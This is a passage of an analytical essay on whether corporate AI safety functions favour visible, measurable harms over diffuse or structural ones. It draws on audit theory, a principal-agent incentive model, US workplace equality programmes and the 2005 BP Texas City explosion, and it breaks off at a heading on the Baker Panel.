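# Why corporate AI safety teams may favour visible, measurable harms

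## The question, the terms and the incentive argument

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) employ people to keep their products from causing harm. Some work in teams called ethics, responsible AI or trust and safety. Others test new models for dangerous abilities, or sit on the committees that approve a launch. These teams, committees and procedures make up a company's *safety function*. Banks, drug makers and oil companies have had such functions for much longer. Research on compliance offices in other industries suggests that their staff's attention often drifts toward harms that someone can count, audit or report in a newspaper, and away from harms that are spread thinly over many people or result from slow change in a whole system.

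The question is whether the same thing happens at AI companies. If managers can see one kind of work succeed but not the other, their ordinary decisions about bonuses, staff and promotion could produce the drift without anyone intending it. Ten cases bear on the question, six from AI companies and four from other fields.

Versions of the complaint that AI safety teams favour visible, measurable harms are common in writing about AI. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective paper, argues that the field's habits of evaluation and governance rest on an outdated assumption that most failures occur in one place, show up in a model's output and are easy to recognise at once. But the best-known safety policies of AI companies deal largely with catastrophes that have never happened, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's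 published policy on which dangerous AI capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The frameworks dealt mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities, and autonomous behaviour by AI models. If the claim is to hold, it needs more careful terms than "visible, measurable harms".

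### Four properties that come apart

A harm is *visible* if outsiders can see it and trace it to the company, such as an offensive output or a death reported in the news. A harm is *measurable* if a repeatable test or count exists for it or for a capability that could cause it, even if the harm has never occurred. Work is *auditable* if it leaves records that an outside reviewer can check against a stated standard. A harm is *reputation-sensitive* if news of it would damage the company's standing, whatever the size of the harm.

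The four properties are easy to confuse because an ordinary scandal has all of them, but a harm can have some without the others. One example is an AI model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The capability is measurable because testers can put the same laboratory questions to every new model and compare the scores. The work is also auditable because a reviewer can check the recorded scores against the company's own threshold. But the harm is not visible, since nobody has seen an epidemic that began with a chatbot.

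Slow loss of skill is nearly the reverse. If people who rely on AI for analysis gradually get worse at it, the loss won't be visible on any one day or in any one person. The company's files won't record it, and journalists can't photograph it. To measure it, researchers would have to follow these people for years and compare them with similar people who don't use AI, who are getting hard to find.

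A harm can also be visible but hard to measure. A user's death after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot is immediately visible and terrible for the company's reputation, but the problem builds up over a long exchange that no short test reproduces, so a repeatable test is hard to write. A launch review with all its signatures is fully auditable even if none of the signatories measured anything.

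Loss of skill is also a *diffuse harm*, one spread so thinly over people or time that it is visible only in totals, not in any single case. Even a careful check can miss such harms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a list of risks that outside auditors of AI companies should examine, and tested it against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported harms. The list covered every entry except incidents that did little damage or did not involve the most capable general-purpose systems. This is a sensible way to look for visible harms missing from the list, but it cannot detect missing diffuse harms, because a harm with no identifiable case never becomes an entry.

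*Lagging indicators* count harm that has already happened, while *leading indicators* are signs that the protections against future harm are weakening. The two can diverge, as at BP, where good injury rates were a poor guide to the danger of an explosion. *Symbolic compliance* means policies and offices that signal obedience to a rule but may not change what the rule was meant to change.

### Structural risk

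The last term comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They observed that analysts had come to sort AI risks into two categories, misuse (someone uses the technology for bad ends) and accidents (the system behaves in ways nobody intended). They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in the chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed, when the chain is often much longer. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent reading of that war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to bring about a war that few of them wanted. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example does not depend on the answer.

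A *structural risk* comes from how AI changes institutions, markets or incentives, rather than from a single product fault or bad actor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a counterfactual test. A better-behaved user or a more careful engineer would have greatly reduced the danger from misuse or an accident, but would have made almost no difference to a structural risk. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off. Their examples include workers who lose their jobs because AI makes machines a more attractive substitute, markets that favour big companies, and nuclear forces that become insecure because AI makes submarines and mobile missiles easier to find.

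Structure also influences AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Market competition and career incentives within the company therefore contributed to what looked like a technical accident.

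*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary, notes that defining structural risk by the importance of structural causes gives the category vague boundaries, and that it overlaps with misuse and accident. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, remarked that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, which a company might find very convenient. The word alone does not show whether someone is diagnosing a harm accurately or declining to examine it.

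A harm can be structural, diffuse or, like loss of skill, both. A drug that slightly raises everyone's risk of a heart attack does diffuse harm through an ordinary product fault. A nuclear war that began because AI had unsettled deterrence would be a structural harm but not a diffuse one. Tests of one product at a time tend to miss both kinds of harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this point about social, economic and political effects, and adds that audits of whole systems and organisations are still uncommon in AI.

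### Auditing and the care of reputations

The best-known explanation of why a safety team might favour what can be audited comes from Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, traced the spread of auditing from company accounts to the performance of organisations in general. Politicians and the public wanted accountability, and organisations responded with internal control systems that turned performance into something an auditor could inspect. Power argues that the side effects were often bad for the audited organisations, which began to arrange themselves to suit the inspection.

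Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, made the version of the argument that matters most for safety teams. He distinguished primary risk, the danger an organisation exists to control, from secondary risk, the danger to the organisation itself if it is blamed. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor is sued or loses its good name. Power argued that professions, companies and government agencies were shifting effort from primary to secondary risk, and that this shift produces auditable documentation that lets each person show afterwards that they followed the procedure.

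Power's example of reputation at work is the Brent Spar, an oil installation that Shell planned to sink at sea in 1995. Calculations had ranked sea disposal as the least harmful option for the environment, but campaigners organised a boycott, above all in Germany, and Shell lost money. The option with the lowest calculated primary risk therefore carried a high secondary risk. Power says reputation inverts the accountant's idea of materiality, because a trivial fine can do enormous damage if the press and the courts amplify it, and the firm does not control whether they do.

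None of this requires bad faith. Power argues that it is rational for each teacher, doctor or accountant to guard against blame, and irrational for any one of them to stop alone. This self-protection has collective effects. University references, he notes, have become so bland that employers hire consultants to find out what the references now omit. *Organized Uncertainty* (Power, 2008) argues that risk management creates demands for proof of action, and that those demands create new risks to reputation. *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (Power, Scheytt and colleagues, 2009), a study of English universities, attributes part of the anxiety about reputation to outside bodies that rank and evaluate.

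The evidence for Power's thesis is rather informal, given how influential the thesis is. His 2004 lecture began from his reading of twenty years of accountancy magazines before he threw them out, and he called his observations impressionistic. He also raised a serious objection himself: for a company whose main asset is its brand, secondary risk is primary risk, and managing it is good business. An AI company that depends on public trust might make the same argument. The argument is sound from the standpoint of shareholders, but less convincing from that of people whose injuries never reach the news.

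Power (2019) later softened the thesis in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*. He argued that people who repeatedly produce audit trails come to treat the resulting figures as plain facts, and that this explains why auditing survives criticism. But the same process can give a value a place in an organisation that it would otherwise lack. Once a university or a company must report on diversity or sustainability, somebody's job depends on it. On this view, auditing has benefits as well as drawbacks and is not inherently harmful, so a diffuse harm might get more attention if companies had to report on it.

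Power's theory also makes a prediction that AI companies only partly fulfil. If they were drifting toward what can be audited, their frameworks should contain many commitments that an outsider could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from established risk-management standards. The companies scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances that anyone could verify. That looks more like symbolic compliance than a focus on auditing, or perhaps people in this young field have not yet learned to write a standard. The companies scored close to zero on identifying previously unknown risks, as the claim about drift would predict.

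### An employee with two tasks

Power explains why organisations like records, but he does not say how much effort will shift or under what conditions. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), provides a model of this. It opens with the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Schools can test basic skills but cannot easily test curiosity or creative thinking, so the question is whether these teachers will teach better or just teach to the test.

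In the one-task case, an employee puts in effort *t* at a personal cost of ½*ct*², where *c* sets how quickly the burden of each extra unit of effort rises. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer, who cannot observe effort directly and sees only a signal equal to effort plus a random error with variance σ². Pay is a fixed wage plus a reward rate α for each unit of the signal.

The employee works until the next unit of effort costs as much as it earns, that is until *ct* = α, which gives *t* = α/*c*. So far a higher rate looks better. But the error now makes pay swing up and down for reasons the employee cannot control, and a cautious employee wants compensation for the swings. In the model this compensation comes to ½*r*α²σ², where *r* measures aversion to risk. What employer and employee have to share between them is therefore

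α/*c* − α²/(2*c*) − ½*r*α²σ²

and this is greatest when

α = 1/(1 + *r*·*c*·σ²).

The best reward is weaker when the measure is noisier. If the task is worth *B* instead of 1, *B* replaces the 1 in the numerator.

The employee now has two such tasks, which are equally valuable and independent, meaning that work on one does not make the other more tiring. The first has a good measure, with a variance of 0.25, and the second a poor one, with a variance of 9. If *r* = *c* = 1, the best reward rates are 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 1/10 = 0.1. Since *c* = 1, effort equals the reward rate, so the employee puts eight times as much effort into the first task as into the second, though both are equally valuable. With perfect measures, the employee would put an effort of 1 into each.

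The employer in this example values both tasks correctly and has chosen the best contract available. The second task is neglected only because it is measured badly. Reducing the variance of its measure from 9 to 1 would raise its rate from 0.1 to 0.5. The first task's better measure does not cause the neglect. If that measure became perfect, the first task's rate would rise to 1 and the second's would stay at 0.1.

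Safety staff, however, have limited hours, and Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse tasks that compete for the same effort. In their extreme case, the employee cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between tasks, and enjoys working up to some limit even without a bonus. One unmeasured task is also so important that the job is worthless without it. Their example is a builder who can finish on time, which is easy to check, and can also be careful and helpful, which is hard to check. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even though timeliness can be measured and even if the builder does not mind risk.

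An invented example shows why. Suppose an engineer divides their time between two tasks, only one of which is measured, and happily works ten hours without a bonus. The value of the work is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each task. On a fixed wage, the engineer has no reason to resist the employer's preferred split of five hours each, and the value is 5. If the employer adds even a small bonus for the measured task, the engineer spends every hour on it. The engineer may now work twelve hours, but the value is zero because the other task gets none.

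The reward should shrink gradually between the two extremes. Suppose *c* is still 1 for both tasks, and an extra hour on either one raises the burden of the next hour on the other by *k*. If the unmeasured task earns no bonus but the employee does some of it anyway, the best bonus rate for the measured task is (1 − *k*)/(1 + *r*σ²(1 − *k*²)). With *r* = 1 and the earlier variance of 0.25, this rate is 0.8 when *k* is 0, about 0.42 when *k* is 0.5, and close to 0 as *k* approaches 1. Weak rewards can therefore be the right choice when only part of a job can be measured, even if they look like slack management.

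Competition between tasks isn't enough to explain the drift, because the theory says a sensible employer would weaken the bonus to avoid it. Something must keep rewards strong, such as company-wide targets or promotion committees that want numbers. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should group the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong rewards only in the first. An AI company that sets up a separate research group for effects on society, well away from launch deadlines, would be following this advice. The existence of such a group therefore doesn't refute the incentive argument, but it would count against the argument if the group's findings changed the work done in the other job.

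### Where the model fits, and where commitment breaks it

The model's assumptions are strict. Random error is normally distributed, the employee's aversion to risk does not change with income, and pay rises linearly with the signal. Holmstrom and Milgrom think the model suits commissions and piece rates over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admit to stretching it. Applying it to a safety team stretches it further, because safety teams seldom compete for commissions. One has to read α broadly, as promotion, headcount or influence with an executive.

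Two other assumptions in the incentive model matter more for safety. The first is that *B* is value to the employer. When a harm falls on strangers who will never trace it to the company, *B* may be small even if the harm is great, and the reward will then be small however good the measure. The second is that the standard error is noise, which averages out. Many safety measures are biased, and averaging does not remove bias. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe a health-care model that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in the United States spent less for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were, even though its developers had a precise measure of spending and were explicitly worried about bias.

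The most direct evidence on whether AI companies reward staff in the way the argument needs comes from Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023). *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* is based on interviews with 25 people, most of them AI ethics workers at technology companies. The interviewees described firms that ran on a few headline metrics, usually revenue or product use, and felt pressure to produce figures of their own. Several were spending their time inventing a metric for fairness. Engineers who were offered a fairness toolkit would ask what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, but there was no agreed answer. One former intern had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw strong enough evidence. Ali and colleagues argue that, as a result, staff put effort into measuring something that might not be measurable when they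 could have been acting on it.

This fits the model well, but the sample is small and probably not typical. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The interviews predate most of today's work on dangerous capabilities. They also contain the best evidence against the model's description of employees.

In the competing-tasks case, a tiny bonus has a huge effect because the employee does not care which task gets the hours. People who choose safety work often care a great deal. If an engineer gets private satisfaction worth *v* from each hour on the unmeasured task, a bonus smaller than *v* does not change how the engineer divides the hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this by rejecting the usual assumption that all work is unpleasant, but they do not give the employee a favourite task. Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees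 plainly had one. They kept raising concerns that could stall a launch, at a risk to their own careers, and one woman said that the most committed colleagues treated the work as a vocation. But commitment is a limited safeguard, and another interviewee quit under the strain of being the person who would have to blow the whistle. Power's 2019 paper cites behavioural studies in which heavy control crowds out good motives. If that happens in safety teams, a company can deplete *v* by controlling them too heavily.

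### Three rival explanations

A safety team that concentrates on measured harms might still be doing its job properly. The simplest defence is that the measured harms are the worst ones. A pandemic or an attack on a power grid could kill enormous numbers of people, and a company with limited staff ought to work on those risks before it studies whether people are getting worse at mental arithmetic. On this view, people built the measures because the dangers were grave, and the critics have cause and effect the wrong way round. The order of events can help show whether this is right. So can a grave risk that has no good test, because a company that prioritises by severity will keep working on it. OpenAI's five criteria for choosing which risks to track include both severity and measurability, which makes the two hard to separate.

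Another defence is that a company can fix only what lies in its product. *Astra* (2026), a proposed framework for AI safety, sets aside decline in thinking skills, disruption of work and digital addiction as ill-defined, systemic and beyond technical repair, even though it counts them among the most existential threats that AI poses. Brundage and colleagues likewise limit their audit design to harms that auditors can link directly to a company's action or inaction, which excludes structural risks such as gradual loss of skill. They add that they do not oppose audits of such risks and that disclosure by companies could be useful. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute faults AI risk management for settling into technical tools that suit large companies' routines, but still recommends that those who deploy AI answer for particular uses and not for systemic risks.

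This explanation has considerable merit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves say that many structural risks are beyond the power of any one company or country. But a company's inability to fix a problem is a poor reason not to study it, particularly when only that company has the usage data. The explanation's predictions also differ from those of the incentive argument. If reach is what matters, companies should neglect harms outside the product even when they are easy to count, and attend to harms inside it even when they are hard to count. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a fair test of the second prediction, since the product plainly contributes to it and it is hard to measure. Brundage and colleagues found that company policies only partly cover such harms, and that recent laws in California and New York do not cover them. However, they also found that company policies only partly cover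 misuse and unintended behaviour, so the gap is not specific to harms that are hard to measure.

The remaining defence of favouring measurable harms is that without a measure, nobody can show that safety work helps. A team that cannot show this may be doing nothing, or even doing damage, despite good intentions. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study based on interviews, urges AI ethics teams to track the outcomes of their work over time and to agree on concrete goals with product teams. This is sound advice, but it creates the same pressure that the incentive argument blames for the focus on measurable harms. Some of the practitioners in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) thought misleading metrics were a greater threat than missing ones. One way to tell whether a company wants proof or just prefers easy numbers is to see whether it spends money on developing measures for the harms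 it cannot yet measure.

### What to ask of each case

All these explanations can be true of the same company at once. A list of what its safety function works on will not distinguish between them, but four questions can help.

1. *What did the safety function measure?* The answer has to name the actual test or count, and whether it tracked harm, a capability that could cause harm, or only the completion of a procedure.
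2. *What did it leave out?* An omission counts for most when people at the time knew of the harm and had some means of addressing it. Hindsight makes every gap look like negligence.
3. *Why?* Here the incentive argument has to compete with severity, reach and proof, and with Power's suggestion that the organisation was looking after its own name.
4. *What changed it?* If attention moved only after a scandal, reputation is the likelier cause; if it moved when somebody invented a better measure, then noise was. A new law, or a few stubborn employees who would not let the matter drop, would point to something else again.

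## Workplace equality offices in the United States

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 made it illegal for American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out for themselves how to comply. Over the following decades, many settled on a written policy and a complaints procedure, often with an officer to oversee both, and later added a training course.

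Discrimination is largely a diffuse harm, because when a company passes over a black woman for promotion, her manager can nearly always give another reason. But it is also measurable, because from the 1960s the federal government required larger private employers to report the race and sex of their staff every year. An equality office could use these figures to check whether the company was promoting more women than before. Equality offices therefore show what a safety function does when a reasonable measure of the outcome already exists.

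### A vague law and its interpreters

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known account of how employers responded, which she set out at length in *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016). Her account has five steps and begins with the law itself. The podcast summary *Organizations and Law* (Talking About Organizations, 2024) lists three features that leave employers to interpret a law for themselves: the law is ambiguous, it regulates how organisations operate, and it is weakly enforced.

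An employer in this position wants to be able to show that it takes the law seriously. No civil rights statute required companies to set up any particular office or procedure, but companies created them anyway. Edelman's *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990) tracked personnel practices in 52 organisations using event-history analysis, which relates the timing of each change to the conditions around it. The study found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary decisions by managers look illegitimate, and that formal rights for employees spread as a result.

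In the second step, from the early 1970s, personnel specialists advised companies without unions to adopt grievance procedures, which unionised firms had used since the 1930s. Employment lawyers assured their clients that such structures would protect them from liability. In the third step, the structures spread because companies could safely copy one that had survived a legal challenge. In *Rage against the Iron Cage*, Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev (2015) studied 816 American workplaces. By 2002, more than half of them had a civil rights grievance procedure, and over nine-tenths had performance ratings, which personnel managers had also promoted as a defence against bias.

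Dobbin and Sutton (1998) studied 279 organisations and found that new employment law had led them to create antidiscrimination, safety and benefits departments. Middle managers later stopped connecting these departments with the law and defended them in purely economic terms. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, also describe how "diversity" came to include differences in dress style as well as race, and how racism came to be treated as a matter of personality conflicts.

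Finally, lawyers and judges see the same structures in every large company and start to treat having them as a sign that a company has not discriminated. Edelman called this process *legal endogeneity* because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations it governs.

### What judges accepted as proof

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, tested this last step on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. To draw the sample, they sorted some 51,000 opinions from a legal database by date and took every fiftieth. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how each judge treated 45 kinds of structure, from anti-harassment policies to employee handbooks.

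The researchers counted a judge as deferring only if the opinion treated a structure as a sign of fair treatment without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. In a 1984 case, an appeal court held it against a dismissed man that he had not used his employer's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. In a 2000 New York case, a harassment policy required an employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing. The court acknowledged the defect but ruled for the employer on the ground that "any reasonable policy will do".

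In the district courts, where cases begin, judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, the share rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Judges deferred most when the employee had little power and when they had to rule on something unobservable, such as an employer's intentions. They deferred more often in those cases than in harassment cases, even though the Supreme Court had made complaint procedures legally relevant to harassment. This fits the incentive argument rather well, since judges relied most on the paperwork where the outcome was hardest to see.

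In Krieger and colleagues' statistical model, each structure that a judge deferred to was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of the employee winning anything. The reduction was similar, about 70%, for each structure that the judge had examined and found adequate. Judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

Judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out from written opinions, but they give two reasons to doubt that it explains the whole link. The link remained after they allowed for judges' politics, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who generally favour employees. It also held in a subset of 450 opinions on employers' requests to win without a trial, where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. The researchers think a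 judge is unlikely to break that rule on purpose. The second reason is weaker, because a judge who wants to end a case early may use any available justification. Either way, as the researchers point out, employers read the opinions and learn that a policy helps them win, whether or not it works.

### Which measures changed who became a manager

The judges were inferring fairness from structures that hardly anyone had tested. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) describe their study, *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, as the first systematic analysis. They linked the annual workforce reports that employers had filed with the government to a telephone survey in which personnel managers reported which of seven programmes their workplace had used, and in which years. The data cover 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years of data per workplace. The model compares each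 workplace before and after it adopted a programme, controlling for national trends, lawsuits, the local labour market and many other factors.

Three of the programmes assign responsibility. An affirmative action plan sets yearly goals for hiring and promotion, and federal rules call for a named official to be in charge of it. A diversity committee has members from several departments, and full-time diversity staff work only on diversity. The table gives the estimated change in the odds that a manager belongs to each group. These odds are the number of managers from the group divided by the number of all other managers. A dash means no statistically clear change.

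| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programme | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programme | – | +24% | – |

White men's odds fell by about 8% after a plan, a committee or a networking programme, and did not clearly change after the other measures. All these effects are modest in absolute terms. For example, a committee raised black women's share of management jobs by almost a third, but only from 1.4% to 1.8%.

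Employers did not favour the programmes that worked best. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces offered diversity training, 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff. Training was the most common programme not required by federal rules, yet it had no measurable benefit for two of the groups and did some harm to the third. Kalev and colleagues note that employers use such programmes to defend themselves in court and that courts often accept them as good-faith efforts, so in Power's terms the programmes managed secondary risk.

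Training also lets compliance departments report the share of staff who have completed a course, as they do in fields such as bribery, privacy and workplace safety. This figure is exact, easy to collect and easy for an outsider to check, but it measures how much training the department delivered rather than whether anyone acted differently afterwards. In the survey, 70% of the workplaces that trained their managers made the course compulsory. Many of them could presumably have reported a high completion rate in the same years that black women's odds of holding a management job fell. The workforce totals that would have shown this decline were already in the companies' own filings with the government.

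### Why a named person made a difference

Kalev and colleagues draw their explanation from the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that an executive with a special goal should appoint specialists to pursue it. Department heads have production quotas and financial targets to meet, and they tend to put these ahead of a goal that is everyone's responsibility. Someone whose whole job is equality does not have to choose between them. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put hard-to-measure tasks in a separate job, but the specialist must also be able to reach the people who make the decisions. Dobbin and colleagues quote a diversity manager at a Massachusetts electronics company who described repeatedly asking managers "why this person, why not that person?"

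Such questions would also explain why responsibility made the other programmes work better. Mentoring had no clear effect on black women's odds in workplaces where nobody was responsible for the results, but their odds rose by about 35% where somebody was. After networking programmes began, black men's odds fell by about 16% in workplaces without a responsible person or group, and by about 5% in those with one. For white women, training and the rating of managers both worked significantly better where somebody was responsible. The improvements were uneven, and none of the four programmes matched a committee across all three groups.

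Outside review had a similar effect. The Department of Labor could inspect the employment practices of companies that sold to the federal government. After diversity training, white women's odds fell by about 9% and black women's by about 11% at companies without federal contracts. At contractors, white women's odds rose by about 11% and black men's by about 9% after training. Contracts alone did not raise the odds, so the gain seems to have come from making a weak programme more serious.

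Dobbin and colleagues extended the analysis to Hispanic and Asian employees and to older personnel measures, including the grievance procedures that had impressed the courts. Like job tests and performance ratings, these procedures limit what a manager can decide alone. In workplaces with neither a diversity manager nor a federal contract, job tests for managers reduced the share of management jobs held by each of seven disadvantaged groups, by between 10% and 17%. Federal contractors saw no such losses. Grievance procedures reduced black men's share by 8% and Asian men's by 12%. Federal monitoring removed most of the losses from grievance procedures too, but not those of black men and black women.

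The researchers' explanation is that managers resent controls and find ways round them, for instance by testing only the candidates they do not want, but are more careful when they expect to have to explain their decisions. Expecting a review seems to matter more here than undergoing one. Actual reviews and lawsuits were followed by more women and minorities in management, but they did not make the personnel measures work better, whereas being open to review did. Contracts and diversity managers each helped separately, and having both brought no more benefit than the sum of the two.

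### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody assigned committees to companies at random. Comparing a workplace with itself over time removes the influence of anything constant, such as its industry or a long-standing sympathy for equal opportunity, but not the influence of other changes that coincide with the programme. A new chief executive might appoint a diversity manager and also promote more women, and those promotions would then be counted as an effect of the diversity manager.

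Both research teams looked for signs of this. Kalev and colleagues added markers for the second and third years before each adoption, and most showed no significant effect. Dobbin and colleagues tested each measure as if it had begun three years early. This should have shown no significant effect if the measure itself was the cause, but several combinations of measure and group showed one. The researchers judged that the overall pattern survived, which seems fair, but the ranking of the programmes is more trustworthy than any single percentage, especially as each study tested dozens of combinations. The second study also drew on the same survey as the first, so it extends the first study but doesn't independently confirm it.

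The data also miss a woman's rise from junior manager to vice-president, because the federal form put all jobs above first-line supervisor into one category. The survey recorded whether a workplace offered training in a given year, but not how good it was. Training might also have reduced harassment without changing who got promoted, and neither study would have detected that. The evidence for resentment among managers comes from laboratory experiments and case studies. The workforce data are consistent with such resentment but do not show it directly.

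### When symbols gain force

Edelman's theory allows for structures that begin as symbolic to have real effects. Edelman and Stephen Petterson found in 1999 that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own but did lead companies to recruit more widely, which increased it. Kalev and colleagues confirmed that recruitment can increase diversity, finding that targeted recruitment raised the odds for all three groups by 10% to 14%. They also found that full-time staff had an effect beyond that of recruitment.

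Affirmative action plans are the clearest example of paperwork that came to have an effect. In 1971 the government ordered its contractors to write them. Many failed to write one or let it go out of date, and the goals in the plans were far too optimistic. The economist Jonathan Leonard examined 3,091 contractors with plans and found that virtually none met its goals, but that the goals still increased the hiring of women and black men. However, among 89 California state agencies between 1975 and 1981, those with affirmative action programmes made slower progress in integrating jobs by sex. These agencies were more integrated to begin with, so they may have had less left to do.

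A company's motive for adopting a programme may matter less than one would think. Kalev and colleagues found no difference in results between early and late adopters, although the early adopters were presumably more committed. Early adoption is only a rough sign of commitment, but the finding suggests that a company could set up a committee mainly because its competitors had one and still benefit from it. Power later made a similar argument, that a reporting duty can give a value a place in an organisation.

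The successful structures all had authority over decisions. The 1971 order required the official in charge to have resources, the support of top management and access to it. The official was also accountable for workforce totals, which the government might ask to see if the employer was a contractor. Lawsuits added pressure, and the three groups' odds rose by between 3% and 15% after them. Judicial deference works against this authority and pressure, because an employer that expects to win in court by producing a written policy has less reason to pay for someone who will question its managers' decisions.

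## Injury rates and explosions at BP

Equality offices often had a reasonably good measure of discrimination but made little use of it. The oil company BP, by contrast, constantly used its main safety measure, the injury rate. But its managers also treated that rate as evidence about the risk of explosions, which it did not measure.

Refinery engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. *Personal safety* concerns accidents like slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one worker at a time. *Process safety* concerns keeping dangerous materials and energy inside the equipment, because a leak can cause a fire or explosion that kills many people at once, including people outside the refinery. Gloves, handrails and careful workers prevent many personal injuries. Preventing explosions depends more on design, inspection and maintenance, which are expensive and which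 senior managers control. One kind of safety can therefore improve while the other gets worse, for example if workers use the handrails but the pipes are corroding.

### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that cannot impose fines, investigated for two years. Its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how operators restarted a 170-foot tower after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while almost none flowed out. The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. It showed 7.9 feet and falling when the liquid was at 158 feet, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded.

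The liquid spilled over the top, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack. Neither BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, had connected the stack, a 1950s design, to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. A vapour cloud formed, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited it. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum below the stack. They had just come back from a lunch celebrating the site's excellent injury record, according to the CSB's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012).

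### What BP rewarded

In July 2004, the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining and marketing that their injury rate was the "best ever". Between 2002 and 2004, losses of containment, in which material escapes from the equipment that should hold it, rose from 399 to 607 a year. Chance alone would seldom change counts that large by more than about 60, so the increase was not noise. BP had the figure and did not act on it. The two-task model, in which a task suffers because it is poorly measured, therefore explains only part of what happened.

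Pay explains more of the refinery's focus on injury rates. Its bonus scheme gave cost a weight of 50% and safety a weight of 10%, and in 2003–2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure. In 2003, managers had dropped another measure, the share of process safety action items, such as repairs recommended by an audit, that staff had closed. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager blamed the change in the bonus formula. Budget cuts in the same years may also have slowed the repairs.

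People at the refinery knew about the danger. In late 2004 a consulting firm, Telos, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, and reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought their managers worried too much about seat belts. The consultants reasoned that injuries counted for or against a manager immediately, while the consequences of skimped maintenance might come after someone else had taken over. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

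The CSB also linked the injury rate directly to a decision by BP executives. The company's vice-president for health and safety in refining said they had considered intervening further at Texas City but had decided against it because injury rates had improved.

The main rival explanation is a shortage of money. The refinery had cut capital spending by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and in late 2004 BP's refining executives asked for another 25% budget cut. Repairs would have needed funds even with better indicators, but the good injury rate made it easier to believe that the cuts were harmless. The defences a safety team might offer for concentrating on measured harms do not apply to BP, because an explosion was plainly the graver danger and BP owned the equipment.

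The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, made a similar mistake by choosing sites for inspection largely by their injury rates. It had made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations there and fined BP $21 million.

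### The Baker Panel

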